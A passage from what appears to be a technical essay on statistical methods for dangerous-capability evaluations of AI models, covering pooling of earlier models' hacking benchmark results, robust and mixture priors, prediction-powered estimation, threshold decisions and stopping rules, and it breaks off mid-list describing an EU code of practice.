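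Anthropic ran hundreds of trials on some of its tests, so it had little need to borrow. Borrowing might have misled a smaller evaluation. Suppose earlier AI models solve about 1% of a set of exploit tasks, the evaluator gives the new model's logit a bell-curve prior centred there with a τ of 1, and the new model solves 14 of 20. The sampling variance is 0.24 and w is 0.81, so the pooled estimate is about 45%, although the model solved 70%. A conflict this large is easy to notice, and a prior with heavier tails would pull the estimate down less. If the model had solved 5 of the 20, the pooled estimate would be about 14%, and many evaluators would accept that without checking it.

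### Level or profile?

The miss could have happened because Mythos Preview was better at everything, or because it was unusually good at hacking. An evaluator can use results from other domains to correct for higher overall ability, but not for unusual skill at hacking.

Most of the evidence favours a higher level. *System cards* are documents that developers publish about new AI models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a general capability index adapted from Epoch AI's. A comment below *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 essay on the jump, quotes a later system card that measures the jump on this index. A line through Anthropic's eight leading AI models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. That is about 5 months of progress, compared with 7 months on the hacking index. The 2-month difference is well within the uncertainty,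 though the two trends include different AI models.

GPT-5.5 supports the same conclusion, since it came from another developer and had similar results within weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI considers hacking ability increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, seems at first to show an unusual profile. The table gives the general index and three hacking results: the share of known flaws that an AI model reproduced on CyberGym, the average share of 16 steps towards an exploit that it completed on ExploitBench, and the share of attempts that produced a complete Firefox exploit. The last row is a simple prediction for Mythos Preview. The index rises twice as much from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview as from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, so the prediction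 adds twice the change in logits between the two Opus models to the logits for Opus 4.8.

| AI model | General index | CyberGym | ExploitBench | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 73% | 23% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 79% | 34% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 83% | 62% | 70.8% |
| Mythos Preview, predicted | 158.3 | 87% | 61% | 86% |

On the logit scale, the rise from 8.8% to 70.8% on Firefox is smaller than the general index would predict, although in percentages it looks like a sudden special talent. A steady gain in ability can look sudden because percentages change slowly near zero and quickly in the middle of the range.

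This is weak evidence, however. The two Opus models are only 1.4 points apart on the index, and where Anthropic gives 95% intervals for a model's score, they extend about 4 points or more each way, so the true slope could be very different. Opus 4.8 also came out after Mythos Preview, so nobody could have made this prediction in advance. And although the Firefox result is based on 250 attempts, almost every successful run of Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, so in the first section's terms it is close to a test with two tasks.

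Two later AI models with the same overall level allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports general index scores of 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5, a difference far smaller than the error bars. On a test that gave them about 830 entry points into open-source software and no hints, Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of cases and Mythos 5 in 80%. But Opus 5 produced four complete exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. If they were equally able, a split that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132.

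AI models with the same general ability can differ in how well they build exploits, the most dangerous part of hacking, even when they come from the same developer and do equally well at the step before it. Anthropic reports that it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on hacking. A forecast for Opus 5 based on the general index and the Mythos results would have overstated its ability to build exploits. Such errors matter because safeguards also block legitimate security work. With Anthropic's filters on, Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%.

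A single hacking score can also hide this kind of profile. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for that work, so earlier AI models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. In Anthropic's test without hints, which holds effort more nearly constant, Mythos Preview found at least a crash in 77% of cases, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.8. That suggests a real gain in finding flaws too, at least in code that nobody has recently searched with AI.

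### Releases that stayed on trend

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above the earlier trend on the general index, or less than a month ahead, and Opus 4.8 was on the trend. An evaluator who had stopped borrowing from earlier AI models after the surprise in April would have given up useful information about both. The two models are only mild tests of exchangeability, because they were ordinary successors in an existing line.

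Mythos Preview is a more interesting counter-example because it stayed much closer to the trend in a neighbouring field. When AISI added it to METR's software results, the doubling time changed only from 4.2 months to 4.0. One AI model can't change a fitted rate much, but a departure from the trend as large as the one on AISI's hacking tasks would probably have changed it more. A new kind of AI model can therefore be exchangeable with its predecessors for one capability but not another.

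The higher level has lasted. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's next release, describes that release's general index as right on the "Mythos-era trend". The first AI model of a new kind is the hard case because there are no others like it to borrow from. Once a few exist, they become the natural group to use.

It is not known how often a release is a hard case. Anthropic estimates that by the time of Mythos Preview its AI models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. At the upper end, the recent rate depends on just two models released two months apart. To check whether the jump was unusual, Anthropic refitted its index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This is the right test because a new model may often look like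 a break in the trend when it is released. Anthropic describes the procedure but doesn't report the results, and nobody seems to have published the same test for a dangerous capability.

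## How to limit the borrowing

An evaluator can't know whether the next AI model will resemble its predecessors, as Opus 4.7 did, or differ from them, as Mythos Preview did. But some methods borrow less from old results when the new ones conflict with them. This makes their estimates somewhat less precise for ordinary AI models but reduces the errors for unusual ones.

### Capping how far an estimate can move

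Ordinary shrinkage moves every group the same fraction of the way towards the mean, so the most unusual groups move furthest. Efron and Morris's limited-translation estimator caps this movement. The evaluator calculates the usual pooled estimate and, if it is further from the group's own result than the cap allows, moves the estimate only as far as the cap.

For the baseball data, one version capped the movement at 0.68 standard errors, which changed the estimates for seven of the 18 players. Clemente's rose from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. The cap lowered the worst case for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the expected squared error without pooling, while keeping 80% of the average gain from pooling.

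The cap makes an estimate worse when an extreme result is mostly luck. A player named Munson was hitting .178 early on and hit .316 over the rest of the season. Ordinary shrinkage would have raised his estimate to .244, but the cap held it at .218. Over all 18 players, the cap raised the total squared error from 5.0 to about 5.8. A looser cap would have lowered it to about 4.5, but nobody could have known that when making the estimates in April.

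In the five-domain hacking example, the standard error is 14.4 percentage points, so a cap of 0.68 standard errors is 9.8 points. The cap raises the estimate for web attacks from 70% to 74% and leaves the other four unchanged. An evaluator who is mainly worried about missing a danger could cap only the downward movements, but the estimates would then be too high on average.

*Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) gives a way to limit borrowing from a single outside data set. The estimate moves by a fraction of the difference between the two data sets when that difference is below a cut-off, and by a fixed amount when it is above.

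### Heavy-tailed group distributions

A cap protects the unusual group but doesn't stop it from distorting the estimates for the others. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out that exceptional groups reduce the overall benefit of shrinkage. One reason is that they inflate the estimated spread, τ. In the hacking example, τ is 20 points with web attacks and about 3 without them.

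The bell curve for the groups' true values causes both problems, because it makes very unusual groups almost impossible. Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, replace it with distributions that have heavier tails. One is the double-exponential distribution, which falls off as exp(−|θ−μ|/b). For a result y far above the mean, multiplying this by the bell curve for the data gives

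exp(−(y−θ)²/2s²) × exp(−(θ−μ)/b),

which is a bell curve in θ centred on y − s²/b. However extreme the result, the estimate moves by at most s²/b, so this distribution acts much like Efron and Morris's cap.

The Cauchy distribution has still heavier tails, which fall off as 1/(θ−μ)². When y is far from the mean μ, the estimate moves from y towards μ by about 2s²/(y−μ). This shift shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so in the limit the other groups have no effect on the estimate.

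If both distributions have the same middle half as a bell curve with a τ of 20 points, the estimate for web attacks is about 73% with the double-exponential and 72% with the Cauchy. Both are only slightly higher than the original 70%, because a result 2.7 standard errors from the mean isn't extreme enough for the tails to matter much. Pericchi and Pérez found that heavy tails lowered the prediction error in the baseball data by up to 7%. The drawback is slightly stronger shrinkage for groups near the mean. Five groups are also too few to test the assumed shape of the tails.

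An analyst can also put a heavy-tailed prior on the overall difference between old and new data. In *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, Holzhauer and Weber analyse drug trials with a term for the systematic difference between past and new trials, and give that term a double-exponential prior centred on zero. The analysis borrows fully from past trials when the term is near zero and almost nothing when it is large. An evaluator could use the same term for the difference between earlier AI models and a new generation.

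### Mixture priors

A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the earlier results apply to the new AI model and the possibility that they don't. Schmidli and colleagues proposed this robust version of a historical prior in 2014 for clinical trials, where it has become standard.

Suppose an evaluator predicts from earlier AI models' results that a new model will solve about 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The evaluator expresses this as a Beta(6, 14) prior, which carries about as much weight as 20 task results. The new model then solves 9 of 12 tasks. With that prior alone, the posterior is Beta(15, 17), and the estimate is 47%, although the model solved 75% of the tasks it attempted.

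In the mixture, the Beta(6, 14) prior has a weight of 0.8 and a flat prior has a weight of 0.2. The evaluator calculates the estimate in three steps:

1. Find the probability of the result under each part. Nine successes in 12 tasks have a probability of 0.0079 under the borrowed prior and 1/13, or 0.077, under the flat one.
2. Update the weights. The odds in favour of the borrowed part start at 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying by 0.0079/0.077 gives 0.41, which is a weight of 0.29.
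3. Average the two estimates. The borrowed part gives 47% and the flat part gives 10/14, or 71%, so the mixture gives 0.29 × 47% + 0.71 × 71%, or 64%.

The table shows how the weight falls as the result moves away from 30%.

| Solved, of 12 | Raw rate | Fixed prior | Final weight on borrowed part | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 31% | 0.90 | 32% |
| 6 | 50% | 38% | 0.82 | 40% |
| 7 | 58% | 41% | 0.71 | 45% |
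| 8 | 67% | 44% | 0.53 | 53% |
| 9 | 75% | 47% | 0.29 | 64% |
| 10 | 83% | 50% | 0.10 | 76% |

The mixture protects well against a large conflict but only a little against a moderate one. An AI model that solves half the tasks gets an estimate of 40%, almost as low as with the fixed prior, because such a result is only mildly surprising if the true rate is near 30%.

To see the cost, we can calculate the typical error (the root mean squared error, in percentage points) for several true success rates.

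| True rate | No borrowing | Fixed prior | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.2 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 14.4 | 13.6 | 13.2 |
| 70% | 13.2 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 37.6 | 12.4 |

The mixture keeps most of the benefit of borrowing when the earlier AI models are a good guide and avoids most of the damage when they are not, though in that case it is still worse than not borrowing. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites a harsher warning by Cuffe about clinical trials, that if a trial must control its false-positive rate under every possible conflict, borrowing may not increase its power and may even reduce it. By the same logic, borrowing may not help an evaluator who insists that it never raise the chance of missing a dangerous AI model, however unusual the model.

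### Choosing the weight and the width

The initial weight of 0.8 is a judgement about how likely the earlier results are to apply. One way to check it is to look at the worst case. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes setting the weight before a trial so that the false-positive rate stays below a limit whatever the true response rate is. For AI models, the corresponding error is missing a danger. Suppose an evaluator raises an alarm when the estimate is at least 50%, and the true rate is 60%. The alarm goes off 84% of the time without borrowing, 8% with the fixed prior, 44% with the mixture, and 67% with a mixture that starts at equal weights. If the true rate is 30%, equal weights cause a false alarm 4% of the time, compared with 12% without borrowing.

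The width of the vague part matters as much as its weight. A flat prior is a natural choice for success rates, which lie between 0 and 1, but logits have no limits, so a width has to be chosen. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for bell-curve priors, the odds in favour of the borrowed part after seeing the data are proportional to the starting odds multiplied by the width of the vague part (strictly, by the standard deviation of the results it predicts). This is because a very wide prior gives almost no probability to any particular result. Making the vague part ten times wider therefore has roughly the same effect as raising the starting odds from 4 to 40, or the borrowed part's weight from 0.8 to 0.98.

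When Ratta and colleagues gave the vague part an extreme variance of 10¹⁰⁰, the analysis borrowed fully no matter how strong the conflict was. This is known as Lindley's paradox. An evaluator who widens the vague part to be cautious can end up with no protection. The usual remedy is to make the vague part about as informative as a single observation, but then its centre affects the results. Ratta and colleagues instead recommend a wide vague part with a much lower starting weight on the borrowed part.

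### Letting each group opt out

A mixture prior handles one new AI model and one body of earlier evidence. The exchangeable-nonexchangeable model, which Neuenschwander and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to several groups at once. The model comes from basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases. Each group's true logit has probability π of coming from the bell curve that the groups share. Otherwise, it comes from a separate prior for that group, and the analysis borrows nothing for it. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* reports that the usual advice is to set π to 0.5 for every group, because trial designers rarely have strong evidence about it.

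In the hacking example, suppose the shared curve keeps its mean of 45% and τ of 20 points, and the separate priors are flat. After 10 successes in 12 web attack tasks, the probability that this domain belongs with the others falls from 0.5 to about 0.34, and its estimated success rate is 76%. After 6 successes in 12 privilege escalation tasks, the probability for that domain rises only to about 0.63, although its result is close to the mean. Twelve tasks provide very little evidence about whether a domain belongs with the others, so the analysis borrows less for ordinary domains too. In a full analysis, a domain that probably doesn't belong also has less influence on the shared mean and spread.

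### Discounting in advance

A power prior limits borrowing before any new results arrive. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, so that each old observation counts as a fraction of a new one. If the Beta(6, 14) prior represents 6 successes and 14 failures by earlier AI models, a power of 0.5 turns it into Beta(3, 7). After 9 successes in 12 new tasks, the estimated success rate is (3 + 9)/(10 + 12), or 55%, compared with 47% with a power of 1. With a power of 0.25, it is 62%.

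A fixed discount is simple to explain, but it doesn't depend on whether the new results agree with the old ones. An evaluator who sets it to 0.5 gives up half of the old information about every ordinary AI model and still borrows too much for an unusual one.

The main US guidance on these methods is *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), a non-binding draft from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. It distinguishes static discounting, such as a fixed power prior, from dynamic discounting, such as a mixture prior, in which the data affect how much the analysis borrows. The FDA notes that dynamic methods usually perform better when old and new data conflict, but have more settings to justify.

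Much of its other advice would suit AI evaluations. Sponsors should fix the prior in advance, justify why the outside data are relevant, include unfavourable evidence, and state how many patients' worth of data the prior represents. They should also simulate a range of plausible conflicts before the trial and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. Relevance depends partly on how recent the data are and whether the outcomes were measured in the same way, which for AI models means the same tools, token limits and grading.

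The guidance warns that when a trial in children borrows from adult results without discounting them, the adult results would often be enough to declare success whatever happened in the children's trial. An evaluator can check for the same problem by calculating how strongly the prior alone supports a conclusion. The Beta(6, 14) prior gives an 84% probability that the success rate is below 40% before the new AI model has attempted any tasks.

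### Checking for conflict

An evaluator can also decide whether to borrow by testing whether the new results fit the prior. A prior predictive check calculates how often the prior would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. Under Beta(6, 14), an AI model would solve 7 or more of 12 tasks 8.0% of the time and 8 or more 3.2% of the time. An evaluator who wants false warnings less than 5% of the time would therefore treat 8 or more as a conflict with the prior.

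The next table shows how often this check gives a warning, and the average estimate the evaluator would get by using the fixed prior regardless.

| True success rate | Chance of a warning | Average estimate with the fixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 45% | 11% | 36% |
| 50% | 19% | 38% |
| 60% | 44% | 41% |
| 70% | 72% | 45% |
| 80% | 93% | 49% |

If the true rate is 50%, the check gives no warning 81% of the time, although the average estimate is more than 12 points too low. When there is no warning, the average estimate is even lower, at 36%, because those are the cases where the AI model happened to do worse. So passing the check doesn't justify borrowing, because with 12 tasks it mainly rules out a very large shift.

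More tasks would help only up to a point, because a check can detect only departures that are improbable under the prior. The prior gives a 5% chance to true rates above about 48%, so even an unlimited number of tasks wouldn't produce a warning for an AI model with a true rate of 45%.

Borrowing fully after a pass and not at all after a warning also makes the estimate jump from 41% after 7 successes to 67% after 8, whereas the mixture's estimate rises from 45% to 53%. Holzhauer and Weber describe conflict as a continuum of "prior–data tension" that small samples can rarely settle. That is a good reason to report the check's result alongside the estimate but let a mixture or a heavy-tailed distribution control the borrowing.

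### Leaving out whole groups

All these methods need a starting guess about how well the old results predict new ones. The best source is a record of past prediction errors, but its value depends on which results the evaluator hides. To predict a new AI model, the evaluator should hide whole AI families, developers or generations. (METR's tests with left-out task families serve a different purpose, since they mainly check predictions for new tasks.)

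Suppose prediction errors on a hacking evaluation have three independent sources: an error shared by AI models in the same family, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an error specific to each AI model (8 points), and an error specific to each score (6 points). Suppose also that there are enough results to estimate the first two exactly whenever some of an AI model's scores are visible. The last column converts the error into an equivalent number of tasks at a success rate near 40%, as in the section on benchmarks.

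| What the evaluator hides | Prediction error, in points | Worth in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 6.0 | 67 |
| All scores of one AI model | 10.0 | 24 |
| All scores of one family | 15.6 | 10 |

Testing the method by hiding random scores makes it look too accurate, because the same AI model's other scores, and those of its siblings, reveal errors that would be unknown for a truly new model. When a new family has been tested on 12 tasks, its own results should get a weight of about 0.55. An evaluator who relied on the random-score test would give them only 0.15.

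Real tests show the same kind of gap. The simple regression that Zhang and colleagues tested was far less accurate for AI models that outperformed the earlier ones than for models chosen at random.

Each time the evaluator leaves out a group, they should repeat the whole procedure, including choosing the benchmarks and the number of factors. If the left-out group influenced those choices, the test no longer measures how well the method predicts unseen data. When the group is a generation of models, the fit should use only results that existed when that generation was released.

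The drawback is the small number of groups to leave out. Five developers provide only five largely independent errors, so the estimated spread will be very uncertain, as it was for the five hacking domains. A record of ordinary successors also contains no example of a break in the trend. The evaluator can widen the prior to allow for one, but must use judgement to decide how much.

### Using predictions only to reduce noise

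The methods so far let old results move the estimate and then try to limit the damage. Prediction-powered inference uses old results in a way that leaves no bias on average, even if the predictions are poor. It needs a bank of N tasks, of which the evaluator runs a random sample of n. The estimate is

(average prediction over all N tasks) + (average of result minus prediction over the n tasks run).

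Suppose predictions based on earlier AI models give an average success rate of 30% over a bank of 400 tasks. The evaluator tests a new AI model on 40 of these tasks, chosen at random. The predictions for those 40 average 32%, but the new model solves 24 of them, or 60%. The estimate for the whole bank is 30% + (60% − 32%), or 58%. If every prediction had been 20 points higher, the first term would have risen by 20 points and the second would have fallen by 20, so the estimate would be the same.

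Good predictions make the estimate more precise because the differences between results and predictions vary less than the results. If the differences have half the variance of the results, the standard error in this example falls from about 7.7 points to 5.5. Predictions unrelated to the results would increase the standard error. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an estimator of this kind was the only method that beat a plain average for AI models stronger than the earlier ones.

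Factorized Active Querying, from Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, adds a way of choosing which questions to ask. It starts by fitting a factor model like the one for benchmark scores, but to earlier AI models' answers to individual questions, so that an AI model's factors, u, predict its chance of answering each question correctly. The new AI model starts with the average u of the earlier ones. The method then repeats three steps:

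1. Give every question a probability q of being chosen. The probability is higher when the predicted answer is uncertain or when the answer would help to estimate u. A small uniform share, 5% by default, keeps every question possible.
2. Draw a question, put it to the AI model and record the result z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
3. Compare z with the prediction p for that question, then update u and all the predictions.

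Each draw gives one estimate of the success rate over the whole bank:

(average prediction over all N questions) + (z − p)/(N × q).

The final estimate is the average over all n draws. Dividing by q corrects for asking some questions more often than others. A question with half the usual chance of being drawn gets twice the usual weight when it is drawn.

Wu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any number of draws. They also prove that, under mild conditions, its 95% interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time when the number of draws is large. Neither result requires the factor model to be correct.

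The method was tested on about 4,400 language models from a public leaderboard, with the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. The two question banks held about 12,000 and 9,500 questions. With complete histories, the method needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. It was 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best alternative. The intervals had close to 95% coverage, with no systematic decline for later releases. When a benchmark had no history and the method used information from another one, the gain over uniform sampling was at most 32%.

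### What the guarantee is worth with a few dozen tasks

Coverage was slightly too low even in the smallest samples in those main tests, which had about 240 and 300 questions. The large-sample guarantee offers little assurance with only 30 tasks. With a 5% uniform share, the correction (z − p)/(N × q) can be as large as 20, so one surprising answer to a rarely chosen question could move an average over 30 draws by up to 67 percentage points, compared with less than 2 over 1,200 draws.

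Rare successes cause the opposite problem. Suppose the prediction for every task is 1%, and the AI model fails all 30 tasks in a uniform random sample. Every difference from the prediction is then the same, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval has no width. If the true success rate were 5%, the model would still fail all 30 tasks about 21% of the time. The normal approximation fails in the same way for 0 successes in 20 tasks.

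An interval with a guarantee for any sample size is possible, but Wu and colleagues calculate that a standard method would make it extend 157 percentage points each way, even with 1,200 draws. They think sharper bounds may exist.

A more basic limit is that the guarantee applies only to the success rate on the existing bank of tasks. If evaluators can run every task they have written, the average result is already exact for that bank, apart from run-to-run noise, and predictions add nothing. In many dangerous-capability evaluations, writing the tasks takes the most time and money, and the main uncertainty is about tasks that nobody has written. Prediction-powered methods are more useful when running or grading tasks is the bottleneck, for example when each attempt takes an agent several days or an expert has to judge hundreds of laboratory plans.

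## From an estimate to a statement about a danger threshold

A safety decision usually depends on whether an AI model's true success rate is above a threshold. A point estimate is a poor basis for that decision because it doesn't show how large its error might be.

Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 75% in any of the five hacking domains. The AI model solved 10 of the 12 web-attack tasks, so its estimated success rate in that domain is 83% without pooling and 70% with pooling. An evaluator who compared only the estimate with the threshold would place the model above it without pooling and below it with pooling. But the chance that the true rate is above 75% also depends on the estimate's standard error. If the pooled estimate had a standard error of 2 points, that chance would be less than 1%. The actual standard error is 11.7 points, so the chance is much higher.

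The exceedance probability is the posterior probability that the true rate is above the threshold. Under the normal approximation, it is the area of a standard bell curve to the left of

(estimate − threshold) / standard error.

Without pooling, the estimate is (83.3 − 75)/14.4 = 0.58 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives a 72% probability that the true value exceeds it. With pooling, the estimate is below the threshold, at (70.4 − 75)/11.7 = −0.39 standard deviations, and the probability is 35%. Posterior draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo give the probability without this normal approximation.

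Both probabilities apply only to the tools and instructions used in the test. If better tools would raise the AI model's web-attack rate by 5 points, the pooled probability would be 51% instead of 35%. Underestimating the rate by that much therefore matters about half as much as the choice between pooling and not pooling.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Whether 35% is high enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm means imposing safeguards on an AI model that is below the threshold. Let its cost be 1. A miss means leaving safeguards off an AI model that is above the threshold. Let its cost be L. If p is the exceedance probability, acting has an expected cost of 1 − p and not acting has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than 1 − p, which gives the rule

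act if p > 1/(1 + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, L is 1 and the evaluator should act when the probability is above 50%. In that case, only the unpooled analysis leads to action. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 20% and both analyses lead to action. The analyses lead to different decisions only when L is between about 0.4 and 1.9, so an evaluator who considers a miss at least twice as bad as a false alarm would act whichever analysis they used.

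Comparing a point estimate with the threshold amounts to setting L at 1, because half of a bell curve lies above its mean. Few people would choose that value for a dangerous capability. The pooled estimate reaches 75% only when 11 of 12 tasks are solved, but the exceedance probability passes 20% at 10. Using the 20% cut-off raises the chance of acting from 44% to 74% for a domain with a true rate of 85%, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm from 4% to 15% for a domain with a true rate of 65%.

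Choosing L requires a judgement about consequences, which statistics can't supply. But a developer who accepts the 35% figure and releases the AI model without safeguards is implicitly treating a miss as less than 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the rule, true success rates of 76% and 95% also count as equally bad. If the harm grows with the success rate, the evaluator should average the loss over the whole posterior distribution instead.

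### Counting the domains above a threshold

Counting the pooled estimates above 75% underestimates how many domains are above the threshold, because pooled estimates are less spread out than the true rates. In the normal-normal model, the true rates have variance τ², and the raw results have variance τ² + s², which equals τ²/w. Shrinkage multiplies the raw variance by w², so the pooled estimates have variance wτ².

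Suppose an evaluator tests 100 domains with 12 tasks each, and the mean and τ are the same as in the hacking example. The bell curves imply the following counts.

| What the evaluator counts | Standard deviation, in points | Domains above 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 24.7 | 11 |
| True rates | 20.1 | 7 |
| Pooled estimates | 16.4 | 3 |

The problem gets worse with less data. With three tasks per domain, even a perfect score would give a pooled estimate of only 63%, so the count of pooled estimates above 75% would always be zero.

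The solution is to add up the exceedance probabilities, which gives the expected number of domains above the threshold. In the five-domain example, the probabilities are 35% for web attacks, 1% for privilege escalation and almost zero for the other three. The expected number is therefore 0.36, although no pooled estimate is above the threshold. If the statistical model is right, this sum matches the true count on average over many domains.

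The evaluator can find the probability that at least one domain is above the threshold by taking the share of posterior draws in which at least one is. This accounts for the domains sharing a mean and a spread, which tends to make their estimates too high or too low together. The result can be much higher than any single domain's probability. If 20 independent domains each had a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. With L at 4, these probabilities would justify a single set of safeguards for the whole AI model, but not separate safeguards for any one domain.

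### Where the next run should go

Any money for more testing should go where the results could change the decision. The pooled estimate for cryptography is 26%, so another dozen tasks there would almost certainly leave it well below 75%. More data on web attacks could easily change the decision.

The table compares two ways of getting that data. It uses the first section's formula for tasks and runs, and assumes that differences between tasks make up the same share of the variance as in that section's example. The last two columns show how likely the new results are to reverse the current decision, which is to act if L is 4 but not if L is 1.

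| Next step | Standard error afterwards, in points | Chance of a reversal, L = 1 | Chance of a reversal, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each of the 12 web tasks four more times | 10.7 | 17% | 18% |
| Run 12 new web tasks once each | 9.1 | 27% | 34% |

The 12 runs of new tasks are more informative than the 48 reruns. Reruns may still be the better choice if writing tasks is very expensive, or if the threshold concerns an attacker who can try many times.

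A third option is to run other AI models on the existing tasks. If their results reduced the typical error in predicting the web-attack rate from 20 points to 10, the standard error would fall to 8.2 points, lower than with 12 new tasks. This usually requires several AI models, though in the BenchPress experiments most of the gain came from the first ten. If the new AI model differs from the others, the standard error would understate the uncertainty. Comparison runs are most useful when few AI models have been run on the evaluation and the new one is an ordinary successor. New tasks are safer if the new model might break from the trend.

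The severity of the new tasks matters too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, consider a set of tests ordered by how much danger each one can reveal. The evaluator's estimate is the most severe level that the AI model demonstrably reaches, so it is a lower bound. If the tests have the same sensitivity r at every level, the chance of detecting that an AI model at level y has passed a threshold y* is

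1 − exp(−r(y − y*)).

When r is 1, the chance of detection is 39% for an AI model half a unit above the threshold and 86% for one two units above it. Tests can therefore easily miss an AI model that has only just crossed the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and more severe ones. Their model is theoretical, puts all danger on one scale, and assumes that tests never overstate an AI model's ability, so it is more useful for planning a set of tests than for estimating a real detection rate.

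### When to stop testing

An evaluator can also use the results so far to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that refits a hierarchical Bayesian model throughout an evaluation. By default, it stops when the 97% credible interval for the average score is less than 5 percentage points wide, or when more data barely narrow the interval.

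Pilditch tested this in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs (ten for each of about 200 questions). The software would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, or 59% to 84% where answers were scored only as right or wrong. The scores at the stopping point differed from the scores after all planned runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Pilditch notes that smaller evaluations have less to save.

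In simulations with 20 to 100 questions, intervals with a nominal coverage of 94% contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data and to the indirect way the intervals relate to the population rate. The formula for tasks and runs accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. The intervals describe the average over the questions in the test, so they leave out the uncertainty about which questions are in it. In these simulations, that uncertainty was as large as the uncertainty from the runs, which makes the intervals too narrow by a factor of √2 and reduces the coverage of a 94% interval to 82%. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new tasks could therefore stop too early, after many runs of too few tasks.

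Stopping too early is especially risky when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop. This gives rare successes more time to appear, but the adjustment usually wouldn't apply to an AI model that succeeds 5% of the time.

A threshold decision depends on whether the rate is above the threshold, so precision is the wrong target. If the threshold is 75%, an interval from 20% to 40% is enough to decide despite its width, but a much narrower interval from 73% to 77% is not. A better rule would stop testing once the probability that the rate exceeds the threshold is low or high enough, although checking repeatedly makes a wrong answer more likely.

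Suppose an evaluator starts from a flat prior and clears an AI model as soon as the probability that its success rate exceeds 40% falls below 5%. If the true rate is 45%, a single check after 30 tasks would wrongly clear the model 1.2% of the time, and checks after 10, 20 and 30 tasks would wrongly clear it 4.0% of the time. But the early check would let the evaluator clear a model with a true rate of 10% after ten tasks in 74% of cases.

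Checking the posterior repeatedly doesn't invalidate it. If the prior and the statistical model are right, fewer than 5% of the AI models the evaluator clears will have true success rates above 40%, no matter when testing stopped. But that figure is an average over the prior, and a regulator may want to know the chance of wrongly clearing an AI model with a particular success rate above 40%. To estimate that chance, the evaluator should simulate the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, for several true success rates.

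Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, borrow a different approach from clinical trials. The evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter cut-off at each one to keep the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level. For example, with three checks and a 5% error rate, the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.29 standard errors. One of their rules is to stop when a score is confidently above or below a threshold. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once the interval was within ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. They started with 100 examples per AI model and assumed that average scores follow a bell curve, so the error guarantees may not carry over to a few dozen tasks.

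### When one AI model's evaluation stands for another's

Developers and regulators also borrow evidence without a statistical model, by using an earlier AI model's evaluation in place of a new evaluation of a similar model. The European Union allows this in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) may choose to sign. A signatory can classify a new AI model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference AI model for a particular risk, such as cyber offence.

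The reference must either have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The signatory must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new AI model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new AI model to cause the harm.
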